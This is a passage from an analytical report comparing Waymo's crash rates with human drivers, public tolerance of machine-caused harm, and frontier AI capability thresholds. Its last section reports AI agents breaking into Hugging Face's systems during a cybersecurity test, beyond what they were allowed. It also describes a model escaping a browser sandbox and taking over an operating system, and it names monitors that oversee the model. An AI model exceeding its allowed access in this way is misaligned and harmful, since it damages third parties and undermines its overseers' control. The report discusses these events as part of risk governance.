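The analysis began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The analysis excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. It also excluded two that had no usable description.

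The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each of the remaining 736 crashes if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An inflated airbag always counted as a reason to call, but a complaint of pain usually did not if the person then left the scene. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

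Driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. That figure excludes seven crashes of unknown severity. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

The result depends heavily on the filter. Counting all 372 crashes in the sample that involved driverless Waymo cars would have made Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 clearest cases would have made it 88% lower. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, but to cancel Waymo's advantage they would have had to wrongly reject 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, but the company would have had to overstate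 it threefold to cancel the advantage.

The city results vary much more than the totals.

| Change from human drivers | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | IIHS, injury crashes, to 2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | none recorded | −84% |

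The Austin increase comes from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. With one crash fewer, the result would have been a reduction of about half. (The figure of 4% is from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while the study itself gives 3%.)

The small reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain, but part of the reason may be that police there record fewer minor crashes. Injury crashes made up 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco data. Waymo (2025) removed police-reported crashes from its main results but left the data available to download. Its release notes cited a systematic problem with California's police data.

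The two human benchmarks for San Francisco also differ widely, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. Waymo's latest San Francisco figure is a 90% reduction against its own benchmark, but would be a 47% reduction against the IIHS rate. The IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo because it compares city-centre taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including the suburbs.

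Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, so Waymo may drive more on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that it drives more at dangerous hours. Neither study could adjust fully for these differences, because official mileage figures do not include the time of day.

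### Who hits whom

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against about 404 expected. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. In most of those crashes the Waymo was in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. Even so, it is evidence against the worry that cautious cars brake unexpectedly and so get rear-ended more often than other cars.

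Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others someone hit it from another direction. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, and a Waymo that was hit may still have been partly at fault. At least one was stopped in a no-stopping zone, and a few may have braked for no good reason.

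In one case, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. The car caused harm by staying still, whereas Cruise's car had done so by moving after a collision. In another case, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph and that a human driver could not have slowed as much. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with at drop-off time.

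Passengers, rather than the driving software, can also cause harm. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an earlier review of 45 crashes, reports that seven involved significant injuries and attributes two of those seven to passengers who opened a door into someone's path. Waymo's cars sound a warning to prevent this.

### What the mileage reveals about deaths

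Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles to detect a difference. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars through 2024, but at least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos over the next eighteen months.

On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo at a red light. A 27-year-old man died, and police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. That September in Tempe, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot when a motorcycle struck its rear corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car hit him and drove away. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, according to Waymo's federal report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

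At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If nobody had died, Waymo would have come very close to meeting the usual 95% standard, since a fleet with the human rate would have a 5.2% chance of no deaths over that distance. But such a fleet would have a 21% chance of at most one death and a 43% chance of at most two.

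The right benchmark for Waymo's two fatal crashes is the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes on the same kind of roads, not the national death rate. The IIHS data contain 4,895 such vehicles over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving in four of Waymo's five areas.

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
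| Deaths, all US roads, 2013 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, all US roads, 2013 | 1.50 | 4.1 | 23% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |

Waymo appears safer than human drivers on the local benchmark, the best of the three, but the difference is not quite significant at the 95% level. Its two fatal crashes are two-thirds fewer than the six expected at the benchmark rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 96% fewer to 20% more. The benchmark may be too high because it includes motorcycles and faster suburban roads, and because US death rates have fallen since 2021. If the correct rate were 20% lower, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes at the human rate would rise from 6% to 14%.

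Both fatal crashes count among Waymo's three serious crashes under the company's definitions. A 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore does not show that deaths have fallen by 95%. Deaths might plausibly fall less, because replacing a human driver can eliminate drunk driving and speeding in that car but can do little about another car hitting it from behind at 95 mph.

The Waymos seem not to have caused either death, but if both are excluded for that reason, crashes that human drivers didn't cause must be excluded from the human count too. If human drivers were to blame in half of their six expected cases, the comparison would be zero against three, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5% chance of zero. This is also suggestive, but no more conclusive than the comparison that includes every crash.

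Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many deaths, if the simulated road users behave like real ones.

Another death occurred in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death falls outside both the period and the five areas covered by Waymo's data, so counting it would also require counting the miles driven since June and those driven in newer cities.

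### Critics and replies

According to a Quartz summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and critics want more studies that do not involve the company. The restriction does not make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark uses the same parts of the same cities, but it does limit the conclusion to those streets.

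Waymo's benchmarks cover only surface streets because, the company says, its cars have not yet driven far enough on freeways for a useful comparison. The 82% reduction is therefore not evidence of how safe the cars are on the freeways California barred them from in November.

Some people question whether a car that consults a remote human is driverless. Waymo says that its staff give the car information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found this arrangement consistent with industry practice. Whatever the cars are called, the crash figures measure them and their remote helpers together. The figures would therefore be a poor guide to a service with fewer or less skilful helpers. In Austin, a wrong answer from a helper sent a car past the school bus.

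Critics on *Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), a podcast from the US consumer group Center for Auto Safety, complain that Waymo's statistics exclude pedestrian and cyclist crashes and rely on outdated versions of its cars. The first complaint is wrong about the injury figures, which include both kinds of crash. Waymo excludes them only from a chart about very gentle collisions.

The complaint about outdated versions has more merit, because Waymo pools all its software releases to get enough miles. But the fleet has grown so fast that it drove more than a third of those miles in the first half of 2026. Comparing this update with the previous one, which covered 220 million miles through March (Waymo, 2026), gives a rough check on the latest quarter. The cars had about 28 injury crashes in that quarter against about 160 expected, which is about as good as the earlier record.

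Empty cars also lower Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

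New cars could create a similar advantage, the "risk subsidy" that Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with the company. Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower than that of human drivers in general and 90% lower than that of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment seems to account for little of the difference.

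Delays to emergency crews, like those in San Francisco, rarely appear in federal crash reports, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). In March 2026, for example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Cities would need to count such delays separately.

### Missing miles at other companies

Companies that operate driverless cars in the US must report their crashes but not their mileage. Between 2021 and 2024, IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company because it did not know how far their cars had driven.

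More recent reports have the same problem. From August 2025 to mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries, some of them with a test driver aboard. At Waymo's injury rate, five such crashes would be expected in about 7.5 million miles, and at Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, in about 1.3 million. Zoox's mileage for the period is not public, so its injury rate could be better or worse than that of human drivers.

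Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts its crash descriptions. May Mobility, which runs small services in several US cities, reported two. One of these would be misleading evidence about driverless cars, because the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

In February 2026, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes. In April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, in what appeared to be a sudden failure of the whole service, and several crashes seem to have followed.

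Even Waymo's disclosures are voluntary. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location, with driverless miles separated from supervised ones. They also want NHTSA to keep one clean record per crash, because reading hundreds of descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

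## Public tolerance of harm caused by machines

In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 American adults whether it is safer to ride in a driverless car or one driven by an average person (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Only 7% chose the driverless car, while 65% chose the human driver. Even a safety record as good as Waymo's therefore doesn't guarantee that people will accept driverless cars. Psychologists have tried to measure how much harm people would accept from machines, and to explain why they expect more of machines than of each other.

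### What people put up with and what they say

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from the risks that people already live with, a method known as *revealed preferences*. Its main assumption, as Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, is that society has already found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of any established technology. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than an existing one with similar benefits. A driverless fleet that matched the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would meet this standard. Starr also estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk when they choose an activity, such as skiing, than when others impose the risk on them.

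The assumption that people approve of the risks they take is doubtful for roads. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work, and few know the death rate.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead studied *expressed preferences*, by asking people to rate 30 activities and technologies. Respondents considered most of the risks too high. According to Liu and colleagues, laypeople in that study and in a 2016 study that revisited it wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower. But respondents could ask for safer roads without having to drive more slowly or pay higher taxes to get them.

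Slovic later studied why laypeople and experts rank risks so differently. Experts ranked technologies roughly by how many people they kill each year, and put nuclear power 20th out of 30. Two groups of laypeople put it first, although they estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Their rankings also reflected how dreadful an accident would be, how new the technology was and how little control they had over it. Driving your own car is familiar, feels controllable and seldom kills more than a few people at once, whereas a driverless car is new, its passengers cannot steer it, and one software fault can affect a whole fleet. Slovic's work would therefore predict that people will tolerate fewer deaths from driverless cars than from human drivers.

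### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured that difference by surveying 499 people in China. The figures of "four to five times" and "a hundred times" that Koopman and Widen cite come from this survey. Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated it with 549 people in South Korea.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human drivers or self-driving cars, and showed them a series of risks ranging from one road death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. For each risk, respondents chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The acceptance rate is the share who chose either of the last two. The researchers did not ask anyone how much safer a self-driving car should be.

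Acceptance fell steadily as the risk rose, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the answers well:

acceptance rate = a − b × log₁₀(risk)

Every tenfold increase in risk lowers the acceptance rate by b percentage points. The study fitted one line for human drivers and another for self-driving cars, then used each line to find the risk that a given share of people would accept. Dividing the accepted risk for human drivers by that for self-driving cars shows how many times safer self-driving cars have to be to be equally accepted. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratio for deaths was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

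With the US benchmark, ratios of 4.7 and 5.5 would mean about 0.23 and 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles. But a large ratio can come from a fairly small difference of opinion. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 points for each tenfold increase in risk, and that at any given risk 10 points fewer people accept self-driving cars than human drivers. To win back those 10 points, the cars would have to be 4.6 times safer:

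10^(10/15) = 4.6

The absolute answers are harder to believe than the ratios.

| Chance of dying on the road in a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk that half would accept from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Highest risk that half would accept from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual risk at the time | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it were about 90 times safer than it is, though most of them presumably still travel by road. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. They also warn that people often struggle with very small numbers, and few respondents can have had a clear sense of how 1 in 480,000 differs from 1 in 2 million. The ratios between answers about human drivers and answers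 about self-driving cars are somewhat more reliable, because the same confusion affects both. The "hundred times safer" figure lacks this advantage because it compares what people say about self-driving cars with the real death rate, a test that human drivers also fail.

### Trust and fear

The later studies in the series investigated the reason for the stricter standard. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and told them that the driver or car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students trusted the self-driving car less (5.4 against 6.4), feared it more (6.3 against 4.0) and found the risk of the trip less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance, while fear did not. A survey of 273 South Korean students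 gave the same result, but fear mattered more than trust for their willingness to ride.

The researchers measured trust but did not change it, so they cannot be sure that distrust caused the lower acceptance. Students who were told that the new machine was as safe as a person, and who said they trusted its driving less, may also have doubted the figure. If so, expecting a margin of safety is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and people should need a smaller margin as the evidence improves.

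In the last study, 120 South Koreans evaluated a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as that of the human-driven taxi and were about as willing to ride in it, though they still feared it more. Liu and colleagues see this as confirmation of the four-to-five ratio, but the evidence is weaker than that because the study tested no multiple between one and five. People might have been just as satisfied with a taxi that was twice as safe.

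None of these samples was nationally representative. Interviewers recruited people in parks, shopping centres and similar places for the large surveys, and the later studies relied on students and other young people. Respondents could not yet try a fully driverless taxi, so they were all judging a description.

### The better-than-average driver

A person who switches to a driverless car gives up their own driving, so how safely they think they drive could affect how safe they want the car to be. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested this in *How safe is safe enough?* with three studies of 4,566 Americans in total.

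The first study used a nationally representative US sample. Half the respondents said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the standard that Kalra and Groves found would save the most lives in nearly all their scenarios.

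Respondents also estimated what share of crashes would be prevented if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. Psychologists call this tendency to rate oneself above others the better-than-average effect. Respondents could not rate themselves worse than average on this scale, so the second study asked people to rank themselves against other US drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although the median driver is safer than only 50%. In both studies, people who rated themselves more highly also demanded safer cars.

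Shariff and colleagues also found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's decisions even when they are as good as a person's. People were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. At the very lowest, the pattern reversed, perhaps because a few enthusiasts would try a self-driving car whatever its record.

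If people demand very safe self-driving cars because they overrate themselves as drivers, correcting that belief should make them less demanding. In the third study, half of the participants were told about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. Their average ranking of themselves fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human taxi drivers. But the standard they set for self-driving cars did not change significantly.

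People who overrate their own driving tend to demand safer machines, but the overrating may not cause the demand. Part of the link could come from the survey itself, because people answered both questions on similar 100-point sliders, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. YouGov's 2026 poll also suggests that self-image plays a small part. Most people (65%) thought the human-driven car was safer even when the driver was "an average person", and the share rose only to 72% when the pollsters changed the driver to "you".

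These answers were hypothetical too. Shariff and colleagues point out that passengers often relax soon after getting into a self-driving car, and some then trust it too much. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week by January 2026. Some of those passengers presumably care more about price or privacy than about crash rates. In the YouGov poll, 45% of respondents saw not having to tip as an advantage of driverless taxis, and only 17% mentioned fewer accidents.

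### Who gets the blame

People's reactions to a crash also depend on whom they hold responsible. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a computer shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the computer. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the computer less than when it alone was at fault.

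This suggests that the public may underreact to faults in cars that need human supervision, because there is always a person who should have stepped in. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors likewise charged only the human operator. When a robotaxi crashes with nobody at the wheel, the blame cannot fall on a human driver.

Pollsters get different answers when they ask about the company. In an August 2025 survey, nearly 90% of respondents held Tesla at least partly to blame for deaths involving its "full self-driving" software, Sherwood News reported. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because respondents could blame the driver as well. But it does suggest that jurors may consider the company's responsibility if a lawyer asks them to.

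Liu and colleagues cite other experiments in which people rated crashes caused by self-driving cars as more severe than identical crashes involving conventional cars. A possible reason is betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working. The second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Many preferred the first, accepting almost twice the total chance of a bad outcome to avoid the small chance of being harmed by the vaccine.

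A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may make the public angrier when one kills somebody. Between late 2017 and April 2018, a period that included the Uber death, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73%. Shariff and colleagues advise the industry to talk less about safety and more about convenience. That may be good marketing, but regulators and the public still need the safety figures.

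### Attitudes where robotaxis operate

If unfamiliarity causes much of the distrust, attitudes should improve in cities that have robotaxis. National polls show little enthusiasm so far. In July 2025, 56% of Americans said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi, according to Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025). In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, as Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. The polls worded their questions too differently to show whether reluctance rose between them.

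Americans who live near robotaxis or have ridden in one view them more favourably than other Americans do. The figures below come from Pew, from a market-research survey that Kothari describes, and from a survey of 8,567 adults that Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car*.

| Opinion | With more exposure | With less exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal (Kothari) | 52% in areas with Waymo | 34% elsewhere |
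| Would let their children ride in one (Kothari) | 30% of parents in areas with Waymo | 12% elsewhere |
| Very or extremely comfortable riding (Bishop) | 40% of past riders | 5% of others |
| Comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% of past riders | 21% of others |

These surveys compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show that exposure changed anyone's mind. People who already like the idea are more likely to try a ride, and Waymo began in places where more people may have liked it from the start. The Pew figures are consistent with rides having changed no opinions at all. Only 5% of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders made up 2% of the population, and comfortable non-riders made up nearly 5%. Together they are about 7% of Americans, all of whom may have been comfortable before any of them rode.

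Results from individual cities are mixed. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, which Mass Transit republished, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. The poll followed a power cut the previous December that had left hundreds of Waymos stuck at intersections. In a Texas survey commissioned by an advocacy group, 36% of people in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, where the service is newer, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026).

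Waymo opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, but when the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents in early 2026, only 9% considered its cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Human drivers were rated only slightly higher, with 12% of residents feeling safe from crashes in an Uber or Lyft, according to LAist. Driverless cars were rated better on safety from harassment and crime. Among women, 21% considered them safe in this respect, compared with 13% for rides with a human driver. When people say that a taxi is safe, they may be thinking of the driver as well as the risk of a crash.

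Better evidence would come from tracking opinion over time. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while more of them considered using it. A larger fleet could explain both changes, because it is useful to more people and its failures make the news more often.

### Polls about AI catastrophe

Pollsters have asked many people how likely they think advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, but the answers don't show what probability people would accept. Somebody may think the risk is 1% and consider that far too high, or think it is 10% and want to go ahead because of the benefits.

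The wording of the best-known polls makes them hard to use even as measures of belief. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that two-thirds of US adults think such systems are likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop them without proper safeguards. A person who expects excellent safeguards can still agree, because the statement is only about what would happen without them. The condition also already implies some danger, since it is hard to call safeguards "proper" unless their absence would be dangerous.

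Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event about the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, using a question adapted from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. However, the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, the organisers had altered the question slightly, and AI had advanced between the surveys. Some researchers object to the question itself. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in a similar survey, complained that the question did not specify how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

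Asking people to rate "risk" without a probability is no better. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible developments over the next ten years on scales from −100% to 100%. They gave "destroys humanity" a risk score of 42% and "supervises our private life" 67%. They also rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less negative overall. Hardly anyone can believe that surveillance is worse than extinction. The respondents thought surveillance likely and extinction unlikely, and these expectations probably affected their other ratings.

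Inferring tolerance from how people vote has the same weakness as Starr's method. In a poll of 3,008 US voters in mid-2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline of Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* attributes this difference to indifference. But voters may expect the disaster to come long after the next election, or see no candidate who would prevent it, and neither would mean that they accept the risk.

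A survey question about tolerance would have to state the harm, its probability, the period and the benefit. For example, pollsters could describe an AI system that would cure several major diseases but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing most people within 20 years, and ask whether the government should allow it. They could give different groups different probabilities and plot an acceptance curve like those for road deaths.

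The curve would be hard to interpret. In the driving surveys, the absolute numbers were implausible, and the useful result was the ratio between the figures for machines and human drivers. A survey on AI catastrophe would produce only absolute numbers, because no familiar activity has a known chance of ending civilisation to compare against. If people reject a road risk that they take every day, a regulator could not conclude much from their rejecting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Such a survey could still show whether people would accept *any* chance of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits, and whether they think AI companies should decide.

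### Should regulators follow public demands?

The simplest argument for following public attitudes to risk is that a technology needs public support. Liu and colleagues think that laws allowing self-driving cars merely as safe as human drivers would erode that support, and that crashes involving barely safer cars could put people off for years. They suggest three regions of risk like those used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Cars no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, the tolerable region might begin at four to five times as safe, and cars dozens to hundreds of times as safe would be broadly acceptable. But they do not want regulators to adopt the scheme yet, because a strict rule could lead to many deaths.

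A rule based on the Chinese ratio of 4.7 would ban a fleet with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate. If that fleet could have replaced all US driving in 2013, the ban would have led to about 17,600 additional deaths in a year. Shariff and colleagues therefore say that policymakers should resist the public's "more irrational biases" but take them into account when designing policies.

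Those biases are hard to correct. Telling people that they overrate their own driving did not make them accept machines that were less safe, and a good safety record has not yet convinced most Americans. In the YouGov poll, 34% expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, and 21% expected a decrease. Regulators can still publish reliable comparisons, which Waymo's critics and supporters both need. But they should be careful about calling every doubter irrational, because "a driverless car" in a poll may include vehicles from companies that publish no usable safety data.

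Much of the evidence also concerns what people would choose for themselves. Shariff and colleagues, for example, asked what would persuade people to ride in a self-driving car. Someone who would ride only in a nearly perfect car can keep using human drivers, and that preference is no reason to forbid the car to everyone else. Pedestrians and other drivers can't choose whether to share the road with these cars, so their objections deserve more weight in setting the rules, especially if the cars transfer risk to them.

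Some of what people want has little to do with how many die. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share want to be able to take control of a car if something goes wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI in transport, but they were no less likely to want control and a local say. Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026) reports that people in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars only with a human behind the wheel. Others reject human drivers as the benchmark. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that the cars crash less than people do but still calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Crash data can't refute that objection, which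 is about how many road deaths a city should tolerate.

Treating public demands as evidence of values is risky, because almost any prejudice can be described as a value. The consultant Brad Templeton reminded the Chronicle that people once feared elevators without operators. Keeping the operators forever because of that fear would have been a mistake. A demand is more likely to reflect a real value if it survives good information and experience. Distrust of the driving seems to be lower among people who have taken a ride, though some of that is self-selection. The wish for control and consent is equally common among riders and non-riders, so it is more likely to reflect something people really value.

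A stricter limit on deaths would be a poor response to the public's wish for control and consent. Even a car five times as safe as a human driver gives its passenger no control, and its safety does not mean that the city has agreed to the service. Public hearings, local permits and compulsory crash reports address consent more directly and need not keep a safer car off the road. Manual control is more difficult to provide, because a frightened passenger who grabs the wheel could cause a crash that the computer was about to avoid. A button for requesting that the car pull over would give passengers some control with less of that danger.

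## Acceptance criteria in use for advanced AI

Companies that develop frontier AI set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. They test new models against these thresholds and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches one. They rarely state what probability of catastrophe they would accept. Governments have started to refer to the companies' rules in law, but they let the companies decide how much risk is too much.

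### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
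| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

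A model at the High level generally needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or if stolen. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that had become public only that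 summer. During this test, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The safeguards for OpenAI's Astra model had to address both misuse by criminals and attacks the model might launch on its own initiative. An attack of the second kind had already happened earlier that summer, when AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions. On 1 September the company concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and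 it released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

In the meantime, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its new security rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether this kept the promise of 2025 is debatable. The framework left the Critical standard for safeguards to be written later, so OpenAI wrote it when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

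### Why ability stands in for risk

A company can test what a model can do before releasing it, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people want to attack, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards hold. For the worst harms, no record exists from which to estimate any of this.

The same ability can bring very different risks depending on how a model is deployed. Suppose 50 criminal groups would each try one major attack a year, and a model's help would let a fifth of them succeed. If anyone can download the model, the expected number of successful attacks is ten a year. If the model runs only on the company's computers and its safeguards turn away 99% of the groups, the expected number is 0.1. A test of ability gives the same result in both cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises capability thresholds because they mostly capture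 whether a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely.

This criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's framework, because reaching a threshold only starts a second assessment. An internal group of company leaders judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and advises OpenAI's management, which decides. This second assessment is the real acceptance decision, but it has no numerical criterion, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

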